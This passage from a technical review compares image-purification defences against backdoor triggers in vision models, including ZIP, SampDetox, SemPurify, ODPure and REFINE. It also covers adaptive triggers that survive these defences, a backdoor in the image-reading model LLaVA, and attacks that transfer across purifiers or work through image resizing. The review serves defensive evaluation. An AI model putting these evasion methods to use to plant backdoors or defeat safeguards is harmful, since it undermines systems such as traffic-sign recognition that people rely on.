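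But the formula also holds when x is a stop sign and y is a speed-limit sign, so noise that hides every possible trigger will hide the sign too. A faint trigger changes the pixels much less than a different sign would, so a moderate amount of noise can hide the trigger and leave the sign recognisable. With a bold trigger, there may be no such amount. The central trade-off for all these defences, whether they use noise, blur or padding, is that damage strong enough to stop the trigger can also destroy the content.

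Sun and colleagues tested plain noising and denoising with DiffPure, a method designed for adversarial examples. It removed the effect of only some triggers and lowered accuracy on clean images. They suspect that the diffusion model changed the content of the images, which matters most for faces because recognising them depends on small details.

### ZIP: keep the blur, generate the detail

Shi and colleagues' defence, zero-shot image purification (ZIP), limits what the diffusion model can change. "Zero-shot" means that the defender needs no examples of clean or triggered images.

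ZIP first blurs the image by averaging small blocks of pixels. Let A stand for this averaging and A† for copying each average back over its block. Any image x then splits exactly into two parts:

x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

The identity operator I leaves the image unchanged. The first part is a blocky version of the picture, and the second is the fine detail that averaging removes. For example, four grey pixels with brightness 100, 110, 120 and 130 have an average of 115, so the first part is 115 in all four positions and the second is −15, −5, 5 and 15.

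ZIP takes the first part from the incoming image and the second from the diffusion model. If b is the blurred image and g is the diffusion model's current guess at a clean picture, the result is

z = A†b + (I − A†A)g

Shi and colleagues apply this rule at every denoising step, adding noise to the part they keep to match that step's noise level. The diffusion model can generate textures such as fur or brickwork, but it can't change the broad layout of the picture.

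If the trigger adds p to the image, then b contains a blurred copy of p, and an exact version of the equation would also subtract A†Ap. ZIP leaves this term out because the defender doesn't know p. Shi and colleagues argue that the term is usually negligible because attackers prefer faint triggers and a well-chosen transformation weakens them further. The term also has almost no weight in the early denoising steps, when the image is nearly all noise.

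Suppose the trigger adds 80 to the first pixel of the block. The average rises from 115 to 135, and ZIP keeps the 135. The sharp dot is gone, but the whole block is 20 units too bright. Whether that is enough to activate the backdoor depends on the model. *BadToken* (2025) describes a backdoor in LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, and reports that patch triggers in particular could survive ZIP well enough to keep working.

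*BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every image the same way, whatever the trigger. The defence it proposes deals with three kinds of trigger in turn but, according to Yu and colleagues, needs some clean images to set its thresholds.

### SampDetox: light noise everywhere, heavy noise in places

Yang and colleagues began by measuring how much noise different triggers can withstand. They applied ten attacks to 200 CIFAR-10 images each, scored how visibly each trigger changed the image, and recorded how much noise it took to change the model's answer. Light noise changed the answer for every trigger with a low visibility score. The triggers that withstood more noise were all highly visible, so a defence had a good chance of finding them.

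SampDetox, published in 2024, uses this pattern in two stages:

1. It adds 20 steps of noise to the whole image and removes it with a diffusion model.
2. It compares the result with the original, pixel by pixel. Where they differ most, it adds up to 120 steps of noise and denoises again.

The second stage relies on the first stage restoring clean areas more faithfully than triggered ones. Yang and colleagues offer a proof that assumes the diffusion model's training data contained no triggers.

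They also varied the noise in the first stage, with the second stage switched off. The table gives averages over five nearly invisible triggers.

| Steps of noise | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.07% | 62.48% | 27.58% |
| 10 | 91.22% | 78.69% | 12.96% |
| 20 | 90.65% | 86.43% | 1.73% |
| 30 | 86.77% | 84.56% | 1.71% |
| 40 | 82.30% | 83.01% | 1.72% |

With five steps of noise, many triggers still work. With 20, almost all of them fail, and more noise only makes the images harder to classify. Because these triggers are so faint, a moderate amount of noise can disable almost all of them without making the images too hard to classify.

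Restoration mainly improves accuracy. Against a blended pattern, adding noise without denoising cut the attack success rate to 1.53% but left clean accuracy at 59.42%. The full method had an attack success rate of 1.96% and a clean accuracy of 90.23%.

Bold triggers need the second stage. One of the ten attacks, SIG, puts stripes across the whole image. The first stage alone left its attack success rate at 92.33% and recovered accuracy at 9.48%. Adding the second stage brought these to 11.03% and 65.06%, a big improvement but still among the weakest results in the study. Because the stripes cover the whole image, there is no trigger-free area for heavy noise to spare.

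### DataElixir: watch for a change of label

*DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) is designed to clean a training set before anyone trains a model for use. It adds and removes noise over several rounds, saves the intermediate images, and uses a model trained on the suspect data to label each one. A clean picture of a bird should keep the label "bird" throughout. If a trigger has made the model label a picture of a bird "airplane", the label should change to "bird" once the noise has destroyed the trigger.

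The test counts how many of the saved images have the second most common label. If the model labels 12 of them "airplane" and eight "bird", the count is eight. DataElixir marks the original as suspicious if the count reaches its threshold. It then replaces the original with a saved image that is fairly different from it.

With a whole training set, DataElixir can also check whether suspicious images cluster under one label, which is probably the attacker's, and train a fresh classifier to settle doubtful cases. A service that has to answer one request at a time can't do either, but Yu and colleagues adapted the method to run-time images for their comparison. It returned unflagged images unaltered, which kept average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 88.57%, against 75.66% for ZIP. However, if it misses a trigger, that trigger reaches the model intact.

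### SemPurify: describe the image before blurring it

ZIP's diffusion model reconstructs missing detail from a blurred picture. SemPurify, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, also gives its diffusion model information about the original image's content. Before blurring the image, it runs a separate tagging model that produces a list of tags, such as "clock", "church" and "cloudy", and a set of embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that record finer visual features. Stable Diffusion then rebuilds the picture using the blurred image for its structure and the tags and embeddings for its content.

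The tagging model's input also contains the trigger, so this works only if the trigger doesn't distort the description. In one example, a patch made the backdoored classifier label a church as a dog. The patch also led the tagging model to add "daylight" and "lead to" to its list for the church, but nothing related to dogs. The tagging model had no backdoor, and SemPurify assumes it never will.

Yu and colleagues tested the two descriptions separately on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. In one attack the trigger was a cartoon elephant blended faintly into every picture.

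| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 56.78% | 60.22% | 0.31% |
| Embeddings only | 73.42% | 72.58% | 6.96% |
| Both | 79.36% | 77.65% | 6.11% |

Tags alone removed the elephant's influence almost completely, but tags such as "church, clock, cloudy" omit much of the building's detail. The embeddings restored enough detail to raise accuracy by more than 12 points, but probably restored some of the elephant too. This is another form of the same trade-off, because anything that carries detail past the blur can also carry part of the trigger.

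Using both descriptions wasn't always best in this test. Against warping, embeddings alone gave a recovered accuracy of 82.70%, while the combination gave 76.91%. However, the combination reached 82.34% in the paper's main results against what seems to be the same attack, so the difference may not be real.

### How much changes, and how long it takes

Yu and colleagues also measured how closely the cleaned images resembled the input images. The table gives two of their measures for images without triggers. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images. Perceptual difference compares features extracted by a neural network, and a lower value means the images are more alike. The times are for 256 × 256 pixel images on an Nvidia A100 graphics card.

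| Defence | Structural similarity | Perceptual difference | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| SemPurify | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| ZIP | 0.70 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| SampDetox | 0.76 | 0.07 | 12.2 |
| DataElixir | 0.60 | 0.19 | 15.3 |

ShrinkPad's similarity score makes it look worse than it is. The score compares the same position in both images, so shifting the picture lowers the score sharply even if a person could easily recognise it.

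High scores can mislead too, at least for triggered images, because they seem to compare the defence's output with the image that still has its trigger. If so, a defence that does nothing would score a perfect 1. BDMAE, for example, scored 0.99 on warped images, higher than on clean ones.

The times depend heavily on how the researchers ran each defence. Yang and colleagues measured 13.9 seconds for ZIP and 0.50 for SampDetox, the reverse of the order in the table. They used a different graphics card and probably much smaller images, but smaller images can't explain why ZIP was slower in their test. The number of denoising steps is a more likely reason. When they used a faster denoising method, ZIP took 0.35 seconds and SampDetox 0.07. SemPurify was fast but needed 5.8 gigabytes of memory on the graphics card, while each of the others needed less than two.

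### ODPure: 45 versions and a vote

An object detector has a harder job than a classifier because it has to draw a box around every car and pedestrian in a scene and label each one. A blurred edge can spoil a result even when the object is still recognisable. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied ZIP to a backdoored detector in *ODPure*, and the detector's mean average precision fell to 30.6%, compared with 52.8% for the same detector on clean images. This measure rewards a detector for finding real objects and penalises false or badly placed boxes.

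Zeng and colleagues noticed that the effect of damage on a trigger depends heavily on the kind of damage. Defocus blur disabled their chessboard trigger in most images, while a change of contrast hardly affected it. The kind of damage mattered less for ordinary objects. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the right kind, so ODPure, released in September 2026, tries 15 kinds, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at three strengths each.

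A diffusion-based tool restores all 45 versions, and the detector is run on each one. ODPure then groups boxes that have the same label and lie close together. The distance between two boxes is 1 minus their overlap, plus a measure of how far apart their centres are. If two boxes overlap by 0.8 and their centres are 0.02 apart, the distance is 0.22, which is within the limit of 0.5. ODPure discards groups with fewer than about ten boxes, so it would keep a car detected in 40 versions but remove a phantom pedestrian detected in six. From each remaining group, it keeps the box with the highest detector confidence.

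To show why restoration matters, Zeng and colleagues give the detector's accuracy for one kind of damage, moderate defocus blur. The blur cut accuracy from 78.3% to 42.8%, and restoration raised it to 51.5%, recovering only about a quarter of the loss.

The 78.3% is doubtful, though. The images came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and the paper's tables show no accuracy above about 55% on that dataset. What appears to be the same backdoored detector is listed at 52.4% with no defence. If 52.4% is the right starting point, blurring lowered accuracy by about ten points and restoration recovered nearly all of that loss.

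The vote also raised accuracy, from 45.9% for one of the 45 restored versions picked at random to 54.1% for all of them combined. But voting couldn't replace restoration. When Zeng and colleagues left the 45 damaged versions unrestored, the trigger still worked in 94.5% of cases. The whole process takes about 15 seconds per image, nearly all of it for restoration. That might suit an offline safety audit, but it's far too slow for a moving car.

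### REFINE: change what the labels mean

Chen and colleagues think this trade-off limits every defence that only cleans the input. They varied the padding in ShrinkPad and the share of the image that BDMAE hides, and in both cases a lower ASR came with lower clean accuracy. They argue that a defence that cannot identify the trigger's features has to alter all features, including the ones the model needs.

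One possible solution is to work out beforehand what the trigger looks like. Chen and colleagues tried a leading method for this on CIFAR-10. It reconstructed a patch well, but its reconstruction of a blended pattern was quite different from the real trigger.

They also give a theorem. Let M(x) be the protected model's list of probabilities for K classes, and S(x) the cleaned image. Then, on average over the images,

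‖M(x) − M(S(x))‖ ≤ 2α√K · W

where W measures how far cleaning shifts the model's internal features and α depends on the cleaner. If S barely shifts the features of triggered images, the model's answers can't change much, so the attack succeeds. If S shifts the features a lot, clean images may suffer.

The theorem supports the first half of that argument better than the second. It puts an upper bound on how much the answers can change, but doesn't show that a large shift must do harm. It also doesn't rule out a cleaner that shifts triggered images a long way and clean ones hardly at all, which is what SampDetox's second stage attempts. The bound can also be too high to be informative, because α becomes enormous if the cleaner is deterministic. The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off, though they cover only two defences and one patch attack.

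REFINE, their alternative, stops requiring the model's labels to keep their meaning. Suppose the protected model recognises three kinds of sign. The defender fixes a shuffled key:

| Label from the model | Label given to the user |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | Stop |
| Warning | Speed limit |
| Stop | Warning |

The defender then trains S, here a network that redraws images, to turn a clean stop sign into an image the model labels "speed limit". The key changes that label back to "stop". For an image x, the user gets π(M(S(x))), where M is the model and π is the key. S no longer has to preserve the features the model uses to recognise a stop sign, so it can alter the image drastically and may destroy any trigger in it.

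In tests with seven attacks, REFINE kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 3%. Clean accuracy fell by less than three points on CIFAR-10. On 50 classes from ImageNet, it rose slightly in three cases and fell by up to 4.5 points in the other four. When the researchers removed the shuffled key and trained S to preserve the original labels, the ASR was between 63% and 99.5% for six of the seven attacks. Without the key, S can meet its training objective by leaving the image almost unchanged.

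But the key would lower the ASR even if S removed no triggers. Suppose the attacker wants a warning sign to be labelled "speed limit", and the trigger still works. The model outputs "speed limit" and the key changes it to "stop", which is also wrong but doesn't count as a successful attack. Recovered accuracy would show how often this happens, but the main results include only clean accuracy and ASR.

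REFINE also needs unlabelled images from the same source as the model's training data. Yu and colleagues considered this requirement unrealistic for someone using a model through an online service, and left REFINE out of their comparison.

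## How have these defences held up against unfamiliar triggers and attackers who know the defence?

Researchers can test a trigger-removal defence in two ways. They can give it a trigger it wasn't built for, such as a warped image for a defence that looks for patches. Or they can act as an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and picks a trigger that should survive it. The adaptive test is harder, since a defence may cope with many unfamiliar triggers only because nobody chose them to exploit its weaknesses.

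### Six defences and five triggers

Yu and colleagues compared SemPurify with five earlier defences on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Imagenette. None of the defences had clean images or access to the model's internals. The researchers put triggers in 5% of each model's training images and used five kinds:

- a small patch
- a robust patch, which the model has learned to recognise after changes such as resizing
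- random noise blended faintly into the whole image
- a cartoon blended in more faintly still
- warping

The table gives the ASR that remained on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, all five attacks worked at least 99.6% of the time.

| Defence | Patch | Robust patch | Blended noise | Blended cartoon | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 2.85% | 91.14% | 0.56% | 1.57% | 13.22% |
| BDMAE | 0.66% | 16.14% | 30.51% | 97.00% | 57.27% |
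| ZIP | 0.90% | 0.80% | 1.60% | 1.23% | 9.12% |
| DataElixir | 0.96% | 1.02% | 0.97% | 0.89% | 2.77% |
| SampDetox | 1.04% | 1.06% | 0.72% | 1.19% | 0.51% |
| SemPurify | 0.90% | 0.11% | 1.17% | 2.37% | 1.41% |

BDMAE stopped the ordinary patch trigger but struggled with triggers that cover the whole image. This is unsurprising, since it repaints at most a quarter of the image.

ShrinkPad's 91.14% comes from something closer to an adaptive test. Yu and colleagues cite the same 2021 paper for both ShrinkPad and the robust patch that beat it, so the people who proposed the attack knew how the defence worked.

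The four defences that use diffusion models all look strong on CIFAR-10, but its images are only 32 × 32 pixels. Averages over the same five triggers on all three datasets show much clearer differences between the defences. Each cell gives the ASR, then the recovered accuracy.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | German signs | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 21.86%, 43.48% | 8.45%, 44.69% | 20.29%, 58.53% |
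| BDMAE | 40.32%, 45.92% | 26.23%, 65.74% | 35.66%, 44.79% |
| ZIP | 2.73%, 71.71% | 6.77%, 75.29% | 6.61%, 78.79% |
| DataElixir | 1.32%, 68.94% | 13.62%, 34.34% | 34.37%, 55.73% |
| SampDetox | 0.90%, 74.45% | 5.27%, 46.98% | 29.44%, 59.05% |
| SemPurify | 1.19%, 85.00% | 2.35%, 85.76% | 3.18%, 82.57% |

SampDetox had the lowest average attack success rate on CIFAR-10. But on the larger Imagenette images, attacks with a blended-noise trigger still succeeded 97.71% of the time against SampDetox and 96.66% of the time against DataElixir. Both defences had kept the success rate for the same kind of trigger below 1% on CIFAR-10.

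Image size may be part of the reason. The Imagenette images were 256 × 256 pixels, 64 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. If blending changes each pixel by the same amount, the total squared difference ‖x − y‖² between the clean and triggered images is also 64 times as large. The two are then much easier to tell apart after a fixed amount of noise is added, so the model may still detect the trigger. With the cartoon trigger, the ASR after SampDetox was only 1.19% on Imagenette. This fits the explanation, because the researchers blended the cartoon half as strongly as the noise pattern, but the two patterns also differ in other ways.

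Another problem with DataElixir is that it cleans only the images it flags. In the blended-noise test, its clean accuracy was 86.22%, compared with 86.19% for the undefended model, which suggests that it left nearly all the images unchanged.

A defence can also lower the attack success rate (ASR) by badly damaging the image. SampDetox kept the average ASR on German traffic signs to 5.27%, but average clean accuracy fell from 98.08% to 51.94%. Many triggers presumably failed because the defence had damaged the whole image.

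SemPurify had the highest average recovered accuracy on all three datasets. Its weakest results were 7.33% for the robust patch and 6.11% for the blended cartoon, both on Imagenette, and 5.68% for warped German signs. These figures are good, but SemPurify's inventors ran the tests, chose the attacks and set up the rival defences. The main text of their paper reports no test with an adaptive attacker.

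Yu and colleagues also tested two other kinds of model. One was CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions. They attacked it with an invisible learned pattern. ShrinkPad cut the ASR to 0.9% on a set of images of everyday objects, but only to 47.9% on a set of images of cats and dogs. SemPurify cut it to 0.2% and 3.2% respectively.

The other was a model that sharpens low-resolution images, and its trigger made it produce the attacker's picture instead. On a scale where 1 means identical, the output's similarity to that picture was 0.86 with no defence, 0.38 with ZIP and 0.20 with SemPurify. SemPurify also lowered the quality of ordinary outputs from 0.89 to 0.78 on the same scale.

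### Triggers that change from image to image

Every trigger in that comparison of classifiers followed a fixed pattern or rule. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested an input-aware trigger, which varies with the image, on CIFAR-10. Its success rate was 98.12% with no defence, 16.34% with TRIM, 31.40% with ZIP and 47.30% with ShrinkPad.

About one in six images with a constantly changing trigger still fooled the model after TRIM had cleaned them. TRIM did much better against a trigger split into separate pieces, with only 2.03% of images still fooling the model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest this is because a changing pattern rarely matches one in TRIM's memory of earlier triggers and can be hard to isolate as a single region.

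A trigger that differs between images doesn't always defeat TRIM. On larger photographs, TRIM left another such trigger with an attack success rate (ASR) of only 5.13%. That trigger is visible and has a recognisable meaning, so the segmentation model can probably outline it as an object.

The paper's result for a "dynamic" trigger, which also varies, shows very little about TRIM because the attack had apparently failed before TRIM was applied. On the same photographs, this trigger had an ASR of 10.46% before any defence and 5.90% after TRIM. The dataset has ten classes, and if a tenth of the test images already belonged to the attacker's class, a trigger with no effect would score about 10%. Including this attack also distorts the average ASR without a defence, lowering it from 95.45% to 78.45%.

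### ZIP at 4.6% and at 88%

Yu and colleagues tested ZIP against blended triggers on photographs in ten classes, and so did Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. The trigger still worked 4.58% of the time in one study and 88.12% in the other.

The photographs were almost certainly the same. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call their dataset ImageNet-10, but it has 9,469 training images and 3,925 validation images, exactly as Imagenette does. Their bibliography lists Imagenette, and their examples include a tench, a cassette player and a petrol pump, which are three of Imagenette's ten classes. Both teams used images of 256 × 256 pixels. The rest of the set-up differed:

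| | Yu and colleagues | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
| Training images with the trigger | 5% | 10% |
| Blending strength | 0.2 | Not stated |
| ASR without a defence | 99.77% | 99.97% |
| ASR with ZIP | 4.58% | 88.12% |
| Clean accuracy without a defence | 86.19% | 83.26% |
| Clean accuracy with ZIP | 81.55% | 63.15% |

Training on twice as many triggered images could have produced a backdoor that responds even to a damaged trigger, and a stronger blend would be harder to remove. But neither difference explains the last row, where ZIP lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points in one test and by less than five in the other, even though the undefended models were about equally accurate. So ZIP damaged the pictures more in the test where it damaged the trigger less. The two teams probably ran ZIP with different settings, but neither paper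 gives them in its main text.

The two teams may not even have used the same type of trigger. Yu and colleagues blended noise into the whole image. The other team's results caption describes all the triggers as 3 × 3 pixels. If that includes the blended one, it was a faint spot rather than a pattern across the image.

ShrinkPad's results vary just as much between the two papers. On CIFAR-10, "physical" patches kept an ASR of 91.14% in one and 10.13% in the other. The two attacks may be very different despite sharing a name, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe theirs only as simulated physical patches and don't mention training the model on transformed images.

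These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Averaged over each paper's five attacks on CIFAR-10, ZIP easily beat ShrinkPad in the SemPurify comparison (2.73% against 21.86%) but clearly lost to it in the TRIM comparison (35.23% against 8.82%). The two sets of attacks only partly overlap. A label-consistent attack, in which the triggered training images keep their correct labels, greatly worsened ZIP's average in the TRIM paper. This attack survived ZIP 88.20% of the time and wasn't included in the SemPurify comparison.

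Trigger size also affects how well these defences work. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy enlarged a patch from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, ZIP's ASR rose from 5.56% to 39.12%, probably because more of a larger patch survives in ZIP's blurred copy of the image. TRIM's ASR fell from 3.30% to 0.55%, perhaps because a larger patch is easier to outline. In the same test, though, the model's clean accuracy was 87.20% with TRIM and 82.31% without it. Painting over parts of clean pictures shouldn't make them easier to classify, so something else may have differed between the two measurements.

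An ASR measured for one model, trigger and group of settings is therefore a poor predictor of the ASR for another. Because the ASRs reported in two papers can differ by more than 80 points, a difference of two or three points between defences in a single paper means little.

### Choosing a trigger to beat the defence

Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat ODPure themselves by looking for weaknesses in the step that damages the image and the step that restores it with a diffusion model.

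The standard trigger was a chessboard pattern. They first chose a solid-colour patch, because damage such as noise and blur has little effect on an area with no fine detail. They also chose a trigger that resembles a real object, hoping the diffusion model would restore it along with the rest of the scene. They tested each trigger with two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on two sets of everyday photographs. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR that remained across each trigger's four tests.

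| What the attack does | Standard trigger | Object-like trigger | Solid-colour patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabels objects | 1.5% to 17.4% | 19.8% to 46.0% | 52.9% to 72.6% |
| Hides objects | 18.9% to 28.0% | 17.8% to 35.1% | 24.4% to 56.4% |
| Invents objects | 0.0% | 6.7% to 29.2% | 37.0% to 57.0% |

For YOLO on the COCO photographs, the attack success rate for mislabelling was 1.5% with the standard trigger, 31.1% with the object-like trigger and 62.3% with the solid patch. People who understood the defence restored most of the attack simply by changing the trigger's pattern.

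The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the adaptive triggers were smaller than the standard one in the attacks that mislabel or hide objects. But trigger size can't explain the increase in the attacks that invent objects, where all the triggers were the same size and the attack success rate still rose from zero to between 37% and 57% with the solid patch.

In the supplement to Zeng and colleagues' paper, ODPure cuts the attack success rate of the solid patch by at most about 56% in relative terms (from 86.6% to 38.5%), not by over 60% as the main text states. For YOLO on COCO, the cut is only about a third, from 95.0% to 62.3%.

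They also point out that the detector became useful again even when the trigger survived. In the same YOLO test, mean average precision was 4.5% under attack and 44.6% after cleaning, compared with 53.4% on clean images. One possible explanation for this recovery despite an ASR of 62.3% is that ODPure counts votes for each label separately, so a car can keep its correct box and also gain a false one. Falsely detecting a pedestrian is better than missing a car, but it might still make a self-driving system brake.

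These tests probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Zeng and colleagues picked two plausible triggers by reasoning about the defence, and didn't describe searching for the pattern most likely to survive it.

### The tests of Februus

Doan and colleagues also tested Februus against what they call complex adaptive attacks. They built ten backdoored networks with five realistic triggers, and report that Februus cut the attack success rate from 100% to nearly 0% in most cases.

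Some of these attacks were designed to evade only other defences. In a partial backdoor, for example, the trigger works only on images from certain classes, so a face-recognition system might misidentify some people who wear it and not others. This can interfere with defences that search the model for a pattern that works on every image. Februus instead removes the part of each image that most influenced the model's answer, so this attack is much less of a threat to it.

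The same is true of an attack with several triggers, each leading to a different class. Earlier researchers had shown that this attack could fool two defences that try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Februus stops it, which is an advantage over those defences, but this result doesn't test Februus's reliance on a heatmap.

Doan and colleagues report that they also ran the more demanding test of attacking Februus's own functions. Even there, their threat model covers only visible objects that work on any image, and leaves out triggers made of faint noise or abstract features. Februus's good record is therefore little evidence of how it would handle blended patterns or warping, which leave no single region for its heatmap to highlight.

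### A trigger that survived the cleaning of training data

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on developers who use an image generator to expand a small training set. The generator adds an invisible trigger to some of the new images of one class. The attack is "clean-label" because these images keep their correct labels, so checking the labels does not reveal it.

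People couldn't find the triggers by looking, either. The researchers asked 20 volunteers to pick out the altered image from groups of five. They were wrong 80.2% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from random guessing.

Xiang and colleagues then used DataElixir to clean the training images:

| Images | ASR without DataElixir | ASR with DataElixir |
|---|---|---|
| Small objects (from CIFAR-10) | 98.27% | 78.28% |
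| Larger photographs (from ImageNet) | 72.44% | 51.20% |
| Faces (from CelebA) | 97.56% | 81.50% |

DataElixir was designed for this job, but it failed to stop the attack on any of the three datasets. The new model learned a backdoor from the triggers that survived. The researchers don't report a test of run-time cleaning, in which DataElixir or another defence would clean each image that the finished model receives. The attack also wasn't adaptive, because Xiang and colleagues hadn't designed it to defeat DataElixir.

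The result raises a doubt about diffusion-based cleaning in general, because such cleaning relies on triggers looking unnatural. Here a diffusion model had produced the trigger as part of the picture, so another diffusion model might treat it as ordinary detail and restore it. Xiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also worked with only 100 original images per class, so larger training sets could give different results.

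### How often researchers test adaptive attackers

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was higher at security conferences (roughly 67%) than at AI conferences (about 55%).

However, they write in their introduction that defences are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers", which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure. They may have counted papers that discuss an adaptive attacker without seriously testing against one, or they may have exaggerated in the introduction. The 58% figure is more reliable because it comes from a paper-by-paper count. Abad and colleagues add that considering an adaptive attacker isn't enough to show that a defence works.

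Researchers test defences against unfamiliar triggers less than the number of published attacks would suggest. The newest of the five attacks they used most often dates from 2021. Most of the triggers were visible, and only one case used a dynamically generated trigger, although TRIM did worst against input-aware triggers. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

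Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with 16 defences and five attacks. On ImageNet-1K, only one defence kept the ASR at 1% or less and left the model reasonably accurate. The 16 defences don't include any of the run-time cleaners in the SemPurify comparison, so these results can't be used to score those cleaners. But they do match the pattern of SampDetox and DataElixir, which looked much better on CIFAR-10 than on larger images.

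Easy tests are still needed alongside harder ones. In these experiments, one defence left an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8% against a plain patch, the oldest attack.

### Purifying adversarial examples

Researchers have spent longer trying to clean adversarial examples, which need no backdoor in the model, than trying to remove backdoor triggers. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, have often defeated these attempts.

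In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, including several that cleaned or transformed the image. Seven of the nine relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, and they beat six of those completely and the other partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry defeated 13 more defences, even though the inventors of those defences had tried to test them against attackers who adapt to the defence.

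The gradients show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, and an attacker follows them step by step towards a wrong answer. Some cleaning methods, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. Others add random noise, so the gradient changes every time. For methods with no useful gradient, the 2018 attacks calculated one as if the cleaner returned the image unchanged. For methods that add noise, they averaged the gradient over many random runs.

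Diffusion models gave defenders a new kind of purifier, such as DiffPure (2022). Calculating a gradient through all of DiffPure's denoising steps takes a great deal of memory, and attackers can no longer get good results by treating the purifier as if it did nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists ten more diffusion purifiers from 2023 to 2025, and four attacks from the same years that calculate the gradient through a faster diffusion process instead of the slow purifier.

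Wang and colleagues then asked whether an attacker needs to know which purifier a system uses. They designed adversarial examples against one purifier that takes only three denoising steps, and tested them on eight others. Three of the eight were simple filters or JPEG compression, and five used diffusion. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and couldn't query the other systems.

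The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers "may no longer provide reliable protection". They chose a simple attack to show that the weakness comes from what the purifiers have in common rather than from a clever attack.

Two details make the 80.4% less alarming. It includes every wrong answer, whereas the ASR of a backdoor includes only the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker also had complete knowledge of the classifier, an ordinary one used in every system, and only the purifier was hidden.

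Even so, training the classifier itself to resist adversarial examples worked much better in the same study. When Wang and colleagues transferred a similar attack, with the same limit on pixel changes, between classifiers trained this way, it succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. When the attacker had full knowledge of the target classifier, it succeeded between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time.

These figures don't convert into an ASR for trigger removal, because the two kinds of attacker have different advantages. Someone making an adversarial example can tailor each image to the purifier and the model, but can't change the model. A backdoor attacker usually has to choose a trigger before training ends, but can shape the model to respond to it. The robust patch that beat ShrinkPad shows how useful that can be. A trigger can also be large and obvious, whereas the adversarial examples in these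 tests had to stay close to the original image.

The history suggests waiting before trusting a new defence. DiffPure's successors faced a series of improved attacks over several years, most of them from outside researchers. TRIM, ODPure and SemPurify all date from September or October 2026, and the only adaptive tests reported for any of the three are those that ODPure's inventors ran.

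## Can a defence and a vision model read the same image differently?

Before a model can classify an image file, other software has to decode it into pixels and usually shrink it to a fixed size. If a defence and the model it protects use different software for these steps, they may receive different pixels from the same file. This would be the closest visual equivalent of a parser differential, in which a sanitiser and a browser parse the same comment into different trees.

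### Decoding

A JPEG file stores a picture in compressed form, so a program has to calculate the pixel values. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that three common programs, OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, calculate different values from the same file, partly because some of them use a faster method that can reduce quality. Resizing and converting between colour formats add further differences. Accuracy dropped when a model trained with one program's output was used with another's.

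Image libraries still differ in how they crop, resize and round, according to *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), which compares how fast the libraries prepare images for a model. For example, the Pillow version tries up to ten random crops and resizes the whole image if none fits, but other libraries may do something else.

So two programs can get different pictures from one file. These differences are accidental, and a small loss of accuracy doesn't let an attacker control the model's answer, but resizing can.

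### Pictures that change when they shrink

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed that an attacker can prepare a large picture that turns into a different one when software shrinks it. In one test, a person looking at the picture saw a sheep, but Baidu's image service labelled it a grey wolf with 94% confidence. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft, Aliyun and Tencent, even though users of all four services couldn't see how the software resized their images. Nearly all the default resizing methods in three popular machine-learning toolkits were vulnerable, and the effect also appeared in web browsers. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) had already described this kind of attack.

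Developers can't easily avoid resizing, because many classifiers accept only one size of image. Xiao and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's sample models for self-driving cars, which took images of 200 × 66 pixels. The cameras that Nvidia recommended all produced larger images, from 320 × 240 to 1928 × 1208 pixels.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why the attack is possible. (Two of the team, David Klein and Martin Johns, later ran the tests of eleven HTML sanitisers.) Many resizing methods calculate each new pixel from a few of the original ones and ignore the rest. Suppose the picture becomes β times smaller in each direction, and the method uses a square σ pixels wide for each new pixel. The share of the original pixels that affect the result is then at most

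σ² / β²

For example, shrinking a picture from 1,120 × 1,120 pixels to 224 × 224 gives β = 5. The default method in OpenCV and TensorFlow has σ = 2, so at most 16% (4/25) of the pixels affect the result. A person looking at the original sees mainly the pixels that don't affect it.

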